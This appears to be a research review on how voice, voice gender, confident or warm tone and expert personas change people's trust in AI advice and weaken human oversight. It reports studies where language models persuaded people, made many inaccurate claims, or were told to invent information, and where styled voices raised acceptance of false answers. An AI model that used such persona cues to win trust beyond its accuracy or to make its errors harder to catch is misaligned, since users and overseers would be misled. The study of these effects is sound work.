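Researchers have proposed that speech affects people through urgency, through the difficulty of comparing and rereading, or through social presence. Warning researchers also point to urgency, but they attribute it to tone, whereas here it comes from the medium. The difficulty of comparing and rereading fits the automation view, because it makes advice harder to check. Social presence is an explanation from social psychology.

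The test with disappearing text is the most informative so far, because it kept the fleetingness of speech and removed the speaker. It shows that a recommendation can gain influence without any social presence. However, people can't reread disappearing text any more than they can reread speech, so the test does not separate urgency from difficulty. Other experiments help with that:

| Finding | Urgency | Difficulty | Social presence |
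|---|---|---|---|
| People follow disappearing text as often as speech | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Listeners postpone choices more often | Does not fit | Fits | No clear prediction |
| Listeners err towards both too much and too little caution | Does not fit | Fits | No clear prediction |
| A written chatbot can make false answers more credible than a static page | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Fits |
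| Adding a voice to text on a screen raises accuracy ratings | No clear prediction | Does not fit | Fits |

Fleetingness can't explain the small gain in the last row, from Cohn and colleagues, because their listeners could reread the whole answer. No single cause accounts for every row, and the evidence divides roughly by what the researchers measured. Fleetingness has the most support in studies of choices, where people had to act, while social presence has more support in studies of credibility, where they only gave an opinion.

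Designers would need a different remedy for each cause. If people accept errors because spoken advice is harder to follow, an on-screen transcript would help, as long as they look at it. A transcript would do little to reduce the effect of social presence. For that, Anderl and colleagues suggest making the system seem less human when people are searching for information. To counter urgency, the assistant could encourage people to wait before acting.

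### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave people live voice and text versions of the same current AI model, planted errors in its advice and counted how often people acted on the errors. Gaiser and Utz, as well as Anderl and colleagues, included errors but used recordings instead of a live model and collected ratings instead of counting actions. Mariadassou and colleagues measured choices but did not include wrong advice. Tessitore and colleagues used a live model but relied on a questionnaire.

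Jones and colleagues counted how often people gave in to a model's arguments in text conversations, and they have already built much of what a study comparing spoken and written advice would need. Researchers could repeat these experiments with a voice mode, keeping the model and its instructions the same. They would also need to compare transcripts, because a model may give shorter or simpler answers when it speaks.

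Two more groups would help to identify the cause. One would hear the voice and see a transcript, and the other would read text that disappeared. If difficulty or urgency causes the effect, the transcript should remove most of it and the disappearing text should reproduce it. If social presence is the cause, the effect should remain with the transcript and be mostly absent with the disappearing text. Making some people wait a minute before deciding would then separate urgency from difficulty, because urgency should fade during the wait while a listener's memory of the details would get worse.

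The study would have to be fairly large. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who received no feedback accepted 48% of the model's false arguments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 53%, a researcher would need about 1,600 responses to false arguments in each group, and more if each person gave several. An online experiment could recruit enough people, since Mariadassou and colleagues' studies recruited over 6,000.

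It is hard to predict from experiments with recordings of Alexa whether people will accept more errors when they hear advice from a conversational voice model than when they read it. A model that laughs and responds to interruptions may create a much stronger sense of social presence than a smart speaker reading a script. But a listener who misses something can ask such a model to repeat it, or ask whether its second sentence contradicted the first.

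## Does it matter whether the voice sounds male or female?

Most experiments that compare speech with text use a single voice, often Alexa's, so they can't show whether a man's voice would have had the same effect. Aviation researchers studied this question long before smart speakers existed. People once believed that pilots could pick out a woman's voice more easily from radio chatter, presumably because almost all the other voices were men's. Defence Research and Development Canada's *Defence researches audio warning in the cockpit* (2016) reports that later research contradicted this belief.

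The belief seems to have had little influence on Canadian practice. Arrabito reported in *The Relation Of Vocal Emotions And Gender To Convey Urgency* (2001) that nearly all voice warnings in Canadian military aircraft used a male voice speaking in a monotone. The military standards he reviewed gave no reason for the monotone and did not specify the speaker's sex.

### Male and female warnings in the cockpit

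Arrabito had 26 women and 26 men do a visual tracking task and press a button to identify each warning word they heard, such as "Climb" or "Gear". A man and a woman had each recorded six words in an emotional, a monotone and a whispered style. In these early data, people responded 45 milliseconds faster to the woman's voice. Arrabito estimated that responding 60 milliseconds faster might save a low-flying fighter pilot from a crash, so the advantage was close to mattering in practice. He warned that the result might change as he tested more people.

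Arrabito's final results, published in 2009, came from two experiments in which people identified spoken warnings while doing a visual task, according to Defence Research and Development Canada. Against a quiet background, people responded fastest to the monotone and urgent styles, and neither the speaker's sex nor the listener's made a difference. When the second experiment added a babble of voices to imitate cockpit radio, listeners of both sexes identified the man's warnings faster and more accurately than the woman's, unless he whispered. Arrabito declined to generalise from one study, saying that "we can't make a general assumption as to what voice type is better".

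He had good reason to be cautious, because he was comparing one man with one woman. Some other difference between those two people, such as how crisply they pronounced consonants, could explain the result. Testing more listeners would not solve this problem. Researchers need many speakers of each sex to draw conclusions about men's and women's voices in general.

Sex is also only a rough guide to how a voice sounds. Typical male voices range in pitch from 85 to 180 hertz, or vibrations per second, and typical female voices from 165 to 255, according to American Scientist's *How Voice Pitch Influences Our Choice of Leaders*. Going from the middle of the male range to the middle of the female range raises the pitch by 58%. Based on Park and Jang's measurements for native English speakers, this should make a warning sound about 50% more urgent, but speeding up a male voice by 27% should have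 the same effect. Warning researchers such as Judy Edworthy and Elizabeth Hellier therefore attribute differences in urgency between male and female voices to the acoustics, not to whether listeners know the speaker's sex.

### Stereotypes about what men and women know

Social psychologists expect a speaker's sex to matter a good deal, because listeners have ideas about what men and women are good at. In *Are machines gender neutral?*, Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested whether people apply these ideas to computers. Forty participants learned facts about "computers and technology" and "love and relationships" from a computer with a male or a female voice. Another computer, with a different voice, then praised the first computer's teaching. The voices were the only cues to gender.

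Participants showed all three stereotypes that the researchers tested. For example, they found praise more convincing from a male voice, and thought the female-voiced tutor more informative about love and less informative about technology. Afterwards they all denied that the voice had made any difference, and called the idea of stereotyping a computer ludicrous.

A later experiment by Nass's group came closer to measuring deference. A computer argued for one of two options in a series of dilemmas, in an obviously synthetic voice pitched at either 115 or 220 hertz. People accepted suggestions from the lower, "male" voice more often. But the dilemmas were matters of judgement, so the experiment can't show whether people accepted more errors from the lower voice.

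More recent results are less consistent. *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (Jones and Zellou, 2024) reports a version of the 1997 tutoring experiment with 85 students in California and commercial voices from Amazon. Each student heard a female voice give ten facts on one topic and a male voice give ten on another, with the words also on the screen. The students then took a memory test and rated each tutor from 0 to 100 for competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likability. The voice's gender had no significant effect on memory or any of the ratings, whatever the topic.

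Some of the students had tutors with a Castilian Spanish accent, and rated them as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful. They remembered the facts about as well as the other students. So the students did judge a machine by a social cue in its voice, which makes the lack of a gender effect more convincing. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect of gender. Ratings of competence and helpfulness differed in the direction Nass and his colleagues found (p = 0.11 and p = 0.08). Jones and Zellou suggest that gender norms may have changed since 1997, although they also cite a 2020 experiment in which people found a female-voiced assistant more likable and less competent than a male-voiced one.

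Averages over many topics could also hide an effect. Videira and DeAndrea (2026), in *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine*, asked people to rate male and female assistants for competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. People did not prefer female assistants overall. Assistants that seemed very feminine got the highest ratings of all for stereotypically feminine tasks and the lowest for stereotypically masculine ones. The task did not affect the credibility of masculine assistants.

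If this is right, a very feminine general-purpose assistant would gain credibility on some questions and lose it on others. Someone who compared only the overall ratings might wrongly conclude that gender never mattered. But the finding depends partly on how feminine each participant thought an assistant was, which researchers can't assign at random. People who hear a voice as very feminine may also hold the strongest stereotypes.

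The effect of a voice's gender may also depend on its age. *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* (2024) reports an experiment in which people found middle-aged male voices and younger female voices the most persuasive, and were more likely to follow their advice on whether to buy a product. Replacing a young woman's voice with a middle-aged man's might therefore make little difference, even if both age and gender matter.

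The research that comes closest to measuring deference suggests that people don't extend a bias against women's advice to female AI. *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?*, a conference paper from August 2026, describes two experiments in which people made decisions with a partner. In the first, participants accepted less influence from women than from men, but as much from a female AI as from a male AI or a man. The second experiment used two types of task and found no penalty for female AI in either.

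This result fits poorly with the theory that people automatically treat computers like people. The experiment did find a bias against women, so the null result probably doesn't just reflect an insensitive experiment. Participants may have given the AI credit for being an AI, whatever its gender. They were also judging partners whom the researchers presented as male or female, so the result may not fully apply to voices.

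### Persuasion over the telephone

The largest test of voice gender used live phone calls. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study, which Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues published in PNAS in 2026. They recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025 to find out why earlier research had mostly found women less politically persuasive than men. Listeners might take a woman's voice less seriously, or men and women might argue differently. Even trained actors find it hard to keep their manner of speaking constant in a live conversation, but software can give the same kind of argument in any voice.

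Participants first gave their views on government spending on national defence, which people tend to associate with men, and on aid to the poor, which they tend to associate with women. The researchers calculated an attitude score for each issue from three questions: whether the spending does more harm or good, whether it should rise or fall, and whether it strengthens democracy. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the issues and to a male or female caller, balancing the groups by participants' gender and political party.

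Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes the calls, which lasted two or three minutes. The system transcribed what the person said, passed it to the language model GPT-4o and spoke the reply in one of 14 synthetic voices with various accents. It asked what the person thought about the issue, then offered several arguments for the opposite view. The researchers gave the model the same instructions for every voice. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, but the caller did not mention it.

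On average, listeners moved towards the caller's position, and male and female voices were about equally persuasive. Female listeners changed their views more than male listeners did, and views shifted more on defence than on aid to the poor. The difference between male and female listeners is only a correlation, since researchers can't assign listeners a gender.

If most people completed their calls, about 2,150 heard each type of voice, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.03 standard deviations for the difference between the voices. Since the study found no difference, a true one much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely. By comparison, Gaiser and Utz found that hearing answers instead of reading them raised credibility ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though they measured ratings of answers rather than changes in political views.

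The team had earlier put more emphasis on gender. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary on the team's website, also reported no overall difference, but added that female voices, unlike male ones, suffered "important penalties" when they argued for positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. Preece's conference abstract in *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* has the same wording. According to Век, the published paper describes a small penalty in some situations, which was found in an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs further testing.

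All of these accounts describe an experiment with 4,300 people, so the researchers seem to have changed how much weight they give the penalty rather than collected new data. The more cautious version is easier to defend, because researchers who compare male and female voices in eight separate subgroups have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one significant difference even if the voice never matters.

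Another reason for caution is that the caller always argued against the listener's own view, so only people who had opposed more defence spending heard arguments for it. Comparing male and female voices within that group is fair. But if female voices did worse with that group than with people who favoured more spending, the cause could be a difference between the two groups of listeners.

The experiment shows that changing the gender of a voice makes little difference to political persuasion, which differs somewhat from deference. Questions about defence budgets have no agreed right answer, so nobody can count how many errors people accepted. People may also be more guarded when a machine calls them and disagrees with them than when they have asked an assistant for help.

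### When a label is all there is to go on

Gender can matter much more when people know almost nothing else about a machine. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) found this without using voices. In the study, 402 people in the UK played the Prisoner's Dilemma for points worth money. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each player gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if neither does, but a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 100.

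Participants saw a label on the screen that described each partner as a human or a bot, and as male, female, non-binary or of no gender. In reality, the researchers chose every partner's move at random. Participants cooperated with 55% of the bots labelled female and 40% of those labelled male. For partners labelled human, the figures were 62% for female and 39% for male.

Participants also predicted what each partner would do. Bazazi and colleagues define exploitation as defecting against a partner you expect to cooperate. The table combines results for human and AI partners, and its second and fourth columns are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

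| Partner's label | Expected the partner to cooperate | Cooperated | Exploited the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 73% | 59% | 20% |
| Male | 40% | 40% | 11% |
| Non-binary | 66% | 50% | 22% |
| No gender | 61% | 49% | 19% |

Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* emphasises that people exploited AI labelled female. The table suggests that this came mostly from participants' expectations. A player can exploit only a partner they expect to cooperate, and participants expected cooperation from far more female partners than male ones. Among those who expected cooperation, about 28% exploited the partner, whether it was labelled male or female. This calculation can't separate bots from humans, though, and exploitation made up a larger share of defections against bots (41%) than against humans (30%).

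The female label in the game made people more trusting, whereas the female voice in the 1997 tutoring experiment made the tutor seem less informative about technology. These results are compatible because participants in the game were judging a partner's goodwill, while those in the tutoring experiment were judging the tutor's knowledge. A female voice might therefore help an assistant that offers comfort and hurt one that explains computers, as Videira and DeAndrea's results also suggest.

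The game was well suited to bringing out stereotypes because participants saw eight gender labels one after another and had nothing else on which to base a prediction. Participants in the phone experiment heard one voice and several minutes of argument. Gender may matter less when people have arguments or a track record to consider, but none of these experiments varied how much other information participants had.

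The effect is probably small for ordinary advice. Suppose the gender of a voice shifts listeners' threshold for accepting advice by a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly the largest shift consistent with the phone experiment. Someone who follows 80% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice would then follow about 83% and 44%. Like speed, gender would not help listeners tell correct advice from wrong advice. The shift could be larger on a strongly stereotyped topic or with an exaggeratedly feminine voice, and it could reverse on other topics.

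### The objection to female defaults

Critics of female default voices fear that people who hear a woman's voice take orders at any hour, and rarely object, will come to associate women with serving others. This concern doesn't depend on whether people follow an assistant's advice. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites a 2019 estimate that about 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice. *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust* (Goodman) points out that the voices are often young as well.

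People apply gender stereotypes to machines. In *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (Ross, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), listeners heard AI voices from a commercial platform. They more often chose submissive and sexualised terms for the female voices and associated the male ones with dominance, though the voices came from a sexualised range and are not typical of assistants. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) cites research in which male users preferred a feminine voice for an assistant that apologised for its mistakes. IBTimes UK's *AI Gender Pay Gap Exposed as Female-Looking Agent Is Paid 10.25% Less* (2026) describes a virtual-reality study of 189 people in which a female-looking AI assistant earned less than a male-looking one for the same work.

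The objection also assumes that how people treat machines affects how they treat women. Bazazi and colleagues warn that discriminating against AI could foster harmful habits, but neither their experiment nor the others described here tested this. Testing it would mean measuring how people treat women before and after months of using an assistant. Mooshammer and Etzrodt note that users sometimes see a female-voiced assistant as neutral or something else, not female, which might weaken the effect.

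A genderless voice may not solve the problem. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (Abercrombie et al., 2021) cites research in which people still heard ambiguous voices as either male or female. Companies may also have a commercial reason to avoid gender-neutral products, because people feel less attached to them, according to a study of a self-driving car reported in *Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?* (Reese, 2023).

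The small effect of gender on persuasion weakens one possible defence of female defaults, that people need a woman's voice to take in what an assistant tells them. A company that dropped the female default would probably lose little of its assistant's ability to get information across. It could instead give each new user a male or female voice at random and let them change it. Researchers could then compare how the two groups treat the assistant, how often they follow its wrong answers and, with a follow-up survey, what they think about women.

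## Do a confident tone and an expert persona win more trust than accuracy warrants?

Besides choosing a male or female voice, a company decides how confident its assistant sounds, how warm or polite it is, and what role it claims, all of which affect its perceived authority. In people, these cues carry some information. A pharmacist who hesitates may be unsure, and one who claims the title has usually passed the exams. A synthetic voice carries no such information unless its designers build it in, so listeners who give weight to its tone trust the assistant more than its accuracy warrants.

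### What confidence sounds like

Listeners judge how sure a speaker is partly from pitch, intonation, speed and hesitation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, used earlier research on these cues to design several styles of female synthetic voice in Mandarin Chinese. They wanted the authoritative style to be slow and low-pitched, with a few well-timed pauses, and the uncertain style to be slow with frequent pauses.

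Twenty-four listeners heard the recordings without any text and identified the intended style 72% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among the six styles. They were much worse at telling a normal version from an exaggerated one (56%, compared with 50% for guessing). The table shows some of what the researchers measured in the normal versions.

| Style | Average pitch | Speed (sound onsets per second) | Share of time silent |
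|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 248 Hz | 4.6 | 36% |
| Authoritative | 238 Hz | 4.0 | 32% |
| Uncertain | 242 Hz | 3.9 | 38% |
| Friendly | 225 Hz | 3.9 | 35% |
| Urgent | 246 Hz | 4.4 | 33% |

The authoritative and uncertain voices had almost the same pitch and speed. They differed more in how long they were silent and in voice quality, since the authoritative voice was rougher. The friendly voice had the lowest pitch, although the researchers had planned to make it higher, and the urgent voice was slower than the neutral one. If the authoritative voice influences people, a deep pitch is unlikely to be the main reason. In later interviews, participants mentioned intonation more often than any other feature. One said that awkward pauses make a speaker seem to have forgotten something.

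### An increase of over 2,000%

In the main study, 36 young adults used a mock shopping site and a question-answering service. In one task, they chose among several options, one of which the researchers wanted them to pick. When the task was to answer a question, that option was a false answer.

| Task and style | Chose the target, neutral voice | Highest share reported with the style | Gain in percentage points | Relative increase |
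|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, authoritative | 2.9% | 61.7% | 58.8 | 2,028% |
| Questions, authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% | 54.6 | 241% |
| Questions, emotional | 27.2% | 81.8% | 54.6 | 201% |
| Questions, friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% | 21.1 | 61% |

The paper's headline figure of 2,027.6% comes from dividing the gain by a tiny baseline. In percentage points, the authoritative voice's gain was only slightly larger in shopping than in question-answering, but the relative increase was more than eight times as large. The 2.9% baseline is equivalent to one choice out of 34. If one more person had picked the product in the neutral voice, the increase would have fallen to about 950%.

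A gain of nearly 59 points still far exceeds the effects of voice in the larger experiments on spoken recommendations. Contrast may explain much of it, because the researchers apparently used the special voice only for the target option, which would have made that option stand out. The emotional voice raised choices of false answers as much as the authoritative one did, which contrast explains at least as well as authority does. Some participants may also have guessed which option the researchers wanted them to choose. An assistant that always speaks in the same voice would not benefit from contrast.

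The effects were smaller, and sometimes reversed, when participants rated how much they trusted a false statement on a seven-point scale. An emotional voice raised trust from 4.97 to 5.20, but a friendly voice lowered it from 4.91 to 4.42 and an urgent one from 4.78 to 3.85. Participants complained that the friendly voice was too casual or sounded like a sales pitch. In a related task, the uncertain voice made almost no difference (4.52 to 4.67). Zhang and colleagues did not test the authoritative voice in either rating task.

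### Lower voices seem more competent

The clearest evidence on pitch comes from research on elections. *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences* (Cinar and Kıbrıs, 2023) used recordings of six Turkish speakers promising to spend a certain amount per person on health or education. Each recording was made into a higher and a lower version, about 40 hertz apart, and 185 students chose between the two versions as if they were different candidates.

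When both versions promised the same amount, students voted for the lower-pitched one 64.5% of the time. The preference was stronger for male voices (69%) than for female ones (60%). Students also rated the lower-pitched versions as more competent, by 9.4 percentage points, and somewhat more trustworthy. Favoring lower voices probably isn't a useful rule of thumb, because an earlier study that Cinar and Kıbrıs cite found no correlation between politicians' pitch and their leadership ability.

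Judging a candidate is different from following advice, though. The students had to choose between two people who had made identical promises, so they had little besides the voice to go on. Someone who hears advice can reject it, and usually has reasons to consider as well. The preference for the lower voice largely disappeared when the higher-voiced man promised 10,000 lira per person and his rival 9,800, a difference of only 2%. For women, it took a difference of 1,000 lira, or 10%.

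A voice may also persuade people by resembling their own. The University of Cincinnati's *UC research* (2026) describes work by Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor, on timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices of the same pitch and loudness. Hyun compared the voices of entrepreneurs and investors in over 7,000 pitches on the television show *Shark Tank*, and ran four experiments with advertisements. Speakers who sounded more like their listeners were more persuasive. Entrepreneurs and investors who sound alike may also share an age, accent or background, which could explain the *Shark Tank* result but is less likely to explain the experimental results.

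Software can now clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, so an assistant could speak to each user in a voice close to their own. Hyun studied sales and fundraising, where the speaker clearly wants something, and nobody knows yet whether people would accept more wrong medical advice from an assistant that sounds like them.

### Good manners and unreliable machines

Automation researchers use the word "etiquette" for a machine's manners, such as whether it interrupts and whether it asks or demands. *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, a 2004 article by Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller, examined etiquette in machines with hardly any personality. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, used a flight simulator with an automated aid that advised them on engine faults. The aid was polite or rude, and right 60% or 80% of the time. Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation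 Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, reports that people performed nearly as well with the polite, 60% reliable aid as with the rude, 80% reliable one. They also trusted the polite aid more.

Good manners thus offset about 20 points of reliability. But if people had merely accepted more errors from the polite aid, they would have performed worse. The polite aid may just have been easier to work with, because the rude one repeatedly interrupted people, which breaks their concentration whatever they think of the machine. With only 16 participants, the size of the effect is also very uncertain.

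Guyton ran a larger experiment, with 208 students who had to dispatch taxis or select battlefield targets. The students trusted the polite aid more on some questions, but performed better with the rude one in some conditions. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), a journal article on the same design, reports that rudeness increased automation bias and reliance, which improved performance when the aid recommended decisions and was right 80% of the time. Rudeness also made the work feel harder and lowered the students' confidence in themselves, and people who doubt themselves may rely more on a machine, even one they dislike.

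Pak and colleagues' polite chatbot likewise made students more cautious. The two studies aren't fully independent, however, since Richard Pak supervised Guyton's thesis.

In another small experiment, de Visser, Shaw and colleagues (2009, *Could you be a little nicer?*) had 14 people send unmanned vehicles to rescue sites in a simulated fire, with recommendations given in a friendly or rude tone of voice. Preliminary results showed higher accuracy with the rude voice. When the friendly voice was only 60% reliable, participants knew less about what was happening around them than in any other condition. This suggests that a pleasant manner might make people less watchful when advice is unreliable and they most need to pay attention.

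### Warm chatbots and wrong answers

Two experiments from May 2026 tested warmth in written chatbots. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions, each with four possible answers. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Some participants got neutral answers, while others got the same content with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

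Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). It raised agreement with right answers by almost as much, though this was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). The table gives probabilities for a typical participant, calculated from the fitted models.

| Outcome | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a right answer | 75% | 85% |
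| Agrees with a wrong answer | 35% | 53% |
| Finds the right answer when the chatbot is wrong | 15% | 12% |

In signal detection terms, sensitivity fell slightly, from about 1.05 to 0.98, while bias moved from −0.15 to −0.57. Warmth seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer without much affecting how well they told good answers from bad. Researchers who study warnings predict the same pattern for an urgent voice.

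Yazan and colleagues detected no difference in how much people checked a warm chatbot, although social psychologists would expect people to check it less. The estimates of warmth's effect on checking are imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Individual habits mattered much more. 82 people visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who generally trusted chatbots visited such pages less often.

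The estimate for wrong answers is also uncertain. Warmth could have raised the odds of agreement by as little as 8% or almost quadrupled them. The model adjusts for how confident people were and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot, but people gave these ratings after reading its answer, so warmth may have influenced the ratings too.

Accepting wrong answers had little effect on scores because people who rejected them mostly chose another wrong answer. Outside a quiz, rejecting bad advice is often enough to avoid harm. Someone who ignores a false assurance that two sedatives are safe together is protected even if they never learn how the drugs interact.

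In the other experiment, however, a neutral assistant did the most to reduce confidence in the experts it argued against. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, then talked to an assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Adding greetings, praise and emojis weakened the assistant's effect by about seven points on a 100-point scale, as did adding analogies tailored to the participant's job or hobbies. An assistant that used both did about as well as the neutral one.

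Warmth did not detectably affect what people decided. Whichever version of the assistant they used, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the budget changed their minds. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. The experiment can't show over-reliance, because there was no correct decision, but it shows that an assistant's style can change people's attitudes without changing their decisions.

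### Expert titles and robot guides

In the flood experiment, too, the experts had the title and the assistant was presented only as "familiar with the project", but most people who had sided with the experts changed their minds after hearing the assistant's argument. The assistant had an advantage because it spoke last and the experts could not reply. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered the decision without talking to the assistant.

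In *Who's the real expert here?*, people chose a route for a military convoy with advice from a human and a machine. The researchers changed each adviser's description to make it seem more or less expert. Participants were generally biased towards trusting the human. Jones and colleagues found the opposite bias, towards a language model over human advisers, perhaps because the model explained itself better.

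Experiments with robots come closer to measuring obedience. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier and colleagues (2013) asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand, a tedious job that grew longer with every batch. A man supervised 14 of them and a small humanoid robot supervised 13. When people protested, the supervisor urged them to continue. Twelve of the 14 supervised by the man continued to the end of the 80-minute session, compared with six of the 13 supervised by the robot. A gap this large would arise by chance alone about one time in 20.

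The robot had less authority than the man but still kept almost half of its group working on a pointless task. Some of its authority presumably came from the scientists who had put it in charge. Obeying an order to keep working differs from believing a false answer, because people may finish a job they think is pointless just to be polite.

Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot that had already made mistakes. A robot labelled as an emergency guide led each of 26 participants to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the door they had entered through, and all 26 participants followed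 it.

Automation researchers would have expected fewer people to follow the robot after seeing its earlier errors. Only about 13 people saw those errors, so the true rate of following could be as low as 75%, which would still be high. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

A serious objection is that participants knew they were in an experiment. They could reasonably assume that the university would not expose them to a real fire and that the researchers wanted them to follow the robot. On that assumption, they risked nothing by following it. They also had no proof that the back exit was a worse choice, and a robot that navigates badly might still have correct information about the exits. The experiment shows that people will follow an official-looking machine despite its recent errors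 when they have little time and may feel little danger. It did not test tone of voice, since the robot guided them by pointing.

### Facts can outweigh style

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether psychological technique persuades people more than a plain recital of facts, as it should if manner were the main source of influence. In the three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues in writing with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to use one of several strategies, or just to be as persuasive as they could.

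The plain instruction moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The next best strategy beat the plain instruction by only 1.4 points. Two techniques from political campaigning did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties an issue to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out personal experiences. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the person added less than one point.

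The gain in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A participant would therefore have seen at least nine inaccurate claims in a typical conversation instead of about two.

The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

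These results suggest that a persuasive manner can't easily replace substance. But people may not have evaluated the substance carefully, since few could check 25 claims in a conversation of about nine minutes. A steady supply of facts and figures may itself make an assistant seem expert, much as a title or a confident voice does. Hackenburg and colleagues compared argument strategies in text, so they did not measure what a tone of voice might add to the same facts.

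### When ratings and behaviour disagree

An assistant's manner can affect both how people rate it and whether they follow it, but often in different directions. Students trusted a polite aid more but relied more on a rude one. In the Mandarin study, people rated false statements as less trustworthy when they heard them in a friendly voice, yet they picked false answers more often when a friendly voice promoted them. A company that chose its assistant's voice by asking users which one they trusted could easily misjudge which one they would follow.

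There is some evidence that an assistant's manner makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but it is limited. The Mandarin study found a large increase with speech, but it involved 36 people and promoted only false answers. The warmth quiz measured agreement with both right and wrong answers and found similar increases in the odds of each, but it used text. Neither study shows that an authoritative or warm manner makes errors especially hard to spot. It more likely makes people readier to accept advice, whether good or bad.

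In real products, tone and content usually change together. A company that tells a model to act as a confident specialist will probably get firmer wording and more claims. If the extra claims were as unreliable as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-heavy conversations, the persona would make the advice less accurate while making people more willing to follow it.

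## Does persona design weaken human oversight?

A persona that makes people more willing to accept advice can weaken human oversight, but how much depends on which step of oversight it affects. To notice a system's error and reject or stop its output, a person has to suspect that something is wrong, get evidence from outside the system, judge the advice against that evidence, and override the system before it does harm.

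Blanchard and colleagues similarly distinguish skepticism, verification and reliance. People may doubt an answer without checking it, check it without finding the error, or reject it without checking. Nearly all the studies in their review measured reliance, but few measured skepticism or verification directly, so researchers often have to guess which step failed.

If people must complete every step to stop an error, the success rates multiply:

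share of errors stopped = doubted × checked × recognised × overridden in time

Suppose a supervisor doubts 60% of an AI system's errors, checks half of those, recognises the error in 70% of her checks, and overrides the system in time in 90% of the cases she recognises. She stops 19% of all errors. A persona that lowered the share she doubts to 45% would reduce this to 14%, while a stop button that always worked in time would raise it only to 21%. These figures are invented and leave out people who reject advice on a hunch, but a loss at an early step limits what later steps can achieve.

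### What a voice could change at each step

The clearest evidence is about whether people notice errors. Gaiser and Utz found that false information lowered an answer's credibility less when people heard it than when they read it. A conversational style can have a similar effect in writing. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar gave 477 people false health information from a chatbot, and those who got a more conversational version found it more credible. According to McVerry, the false claims included one that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. These ratings came from members of the public, so it is an inference that a lifelike voice would also make a trained supervisor less suspicious. The experiments on spoken warnings suggest that a voice can also help people notice things.

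Independent evidence is harder to get when listening than when reading, because speech has no links to open. Listeners can ask the assistant whether it is sure, but the reply comes from the same source, and a fluent one might feel like confirmation. That is conjecture, though a study of text answers offers related evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 American adults answered hard questions with help from a chatbot. When it gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% said they would ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it explained its answer. However, Cohn and colleagues found that adding a voice to written answers made no difference to people's intention to check.

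A persona should matter less once someone has both the advice and the contrary evidence. In Skitka's study, students who read scenarios containing both generally went with the more reliable source. Speech can still make judging harder, since people who heard weather forecasts in Stokes and colleagues' experiment made less consistent decisions than those who read them. Neither experiment varied the persona.

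Overriding a system takes time and the authority to act. People respond faster to urgent speech, which helps when the system is right but may leave them less time to overrule it when it is wrong. Voice models that users can interrupt could make it easier to object than older assistants did. Researchers have measured the faster responses, but the effects on overriding are inferences.

### Consumers and appointed supervisors

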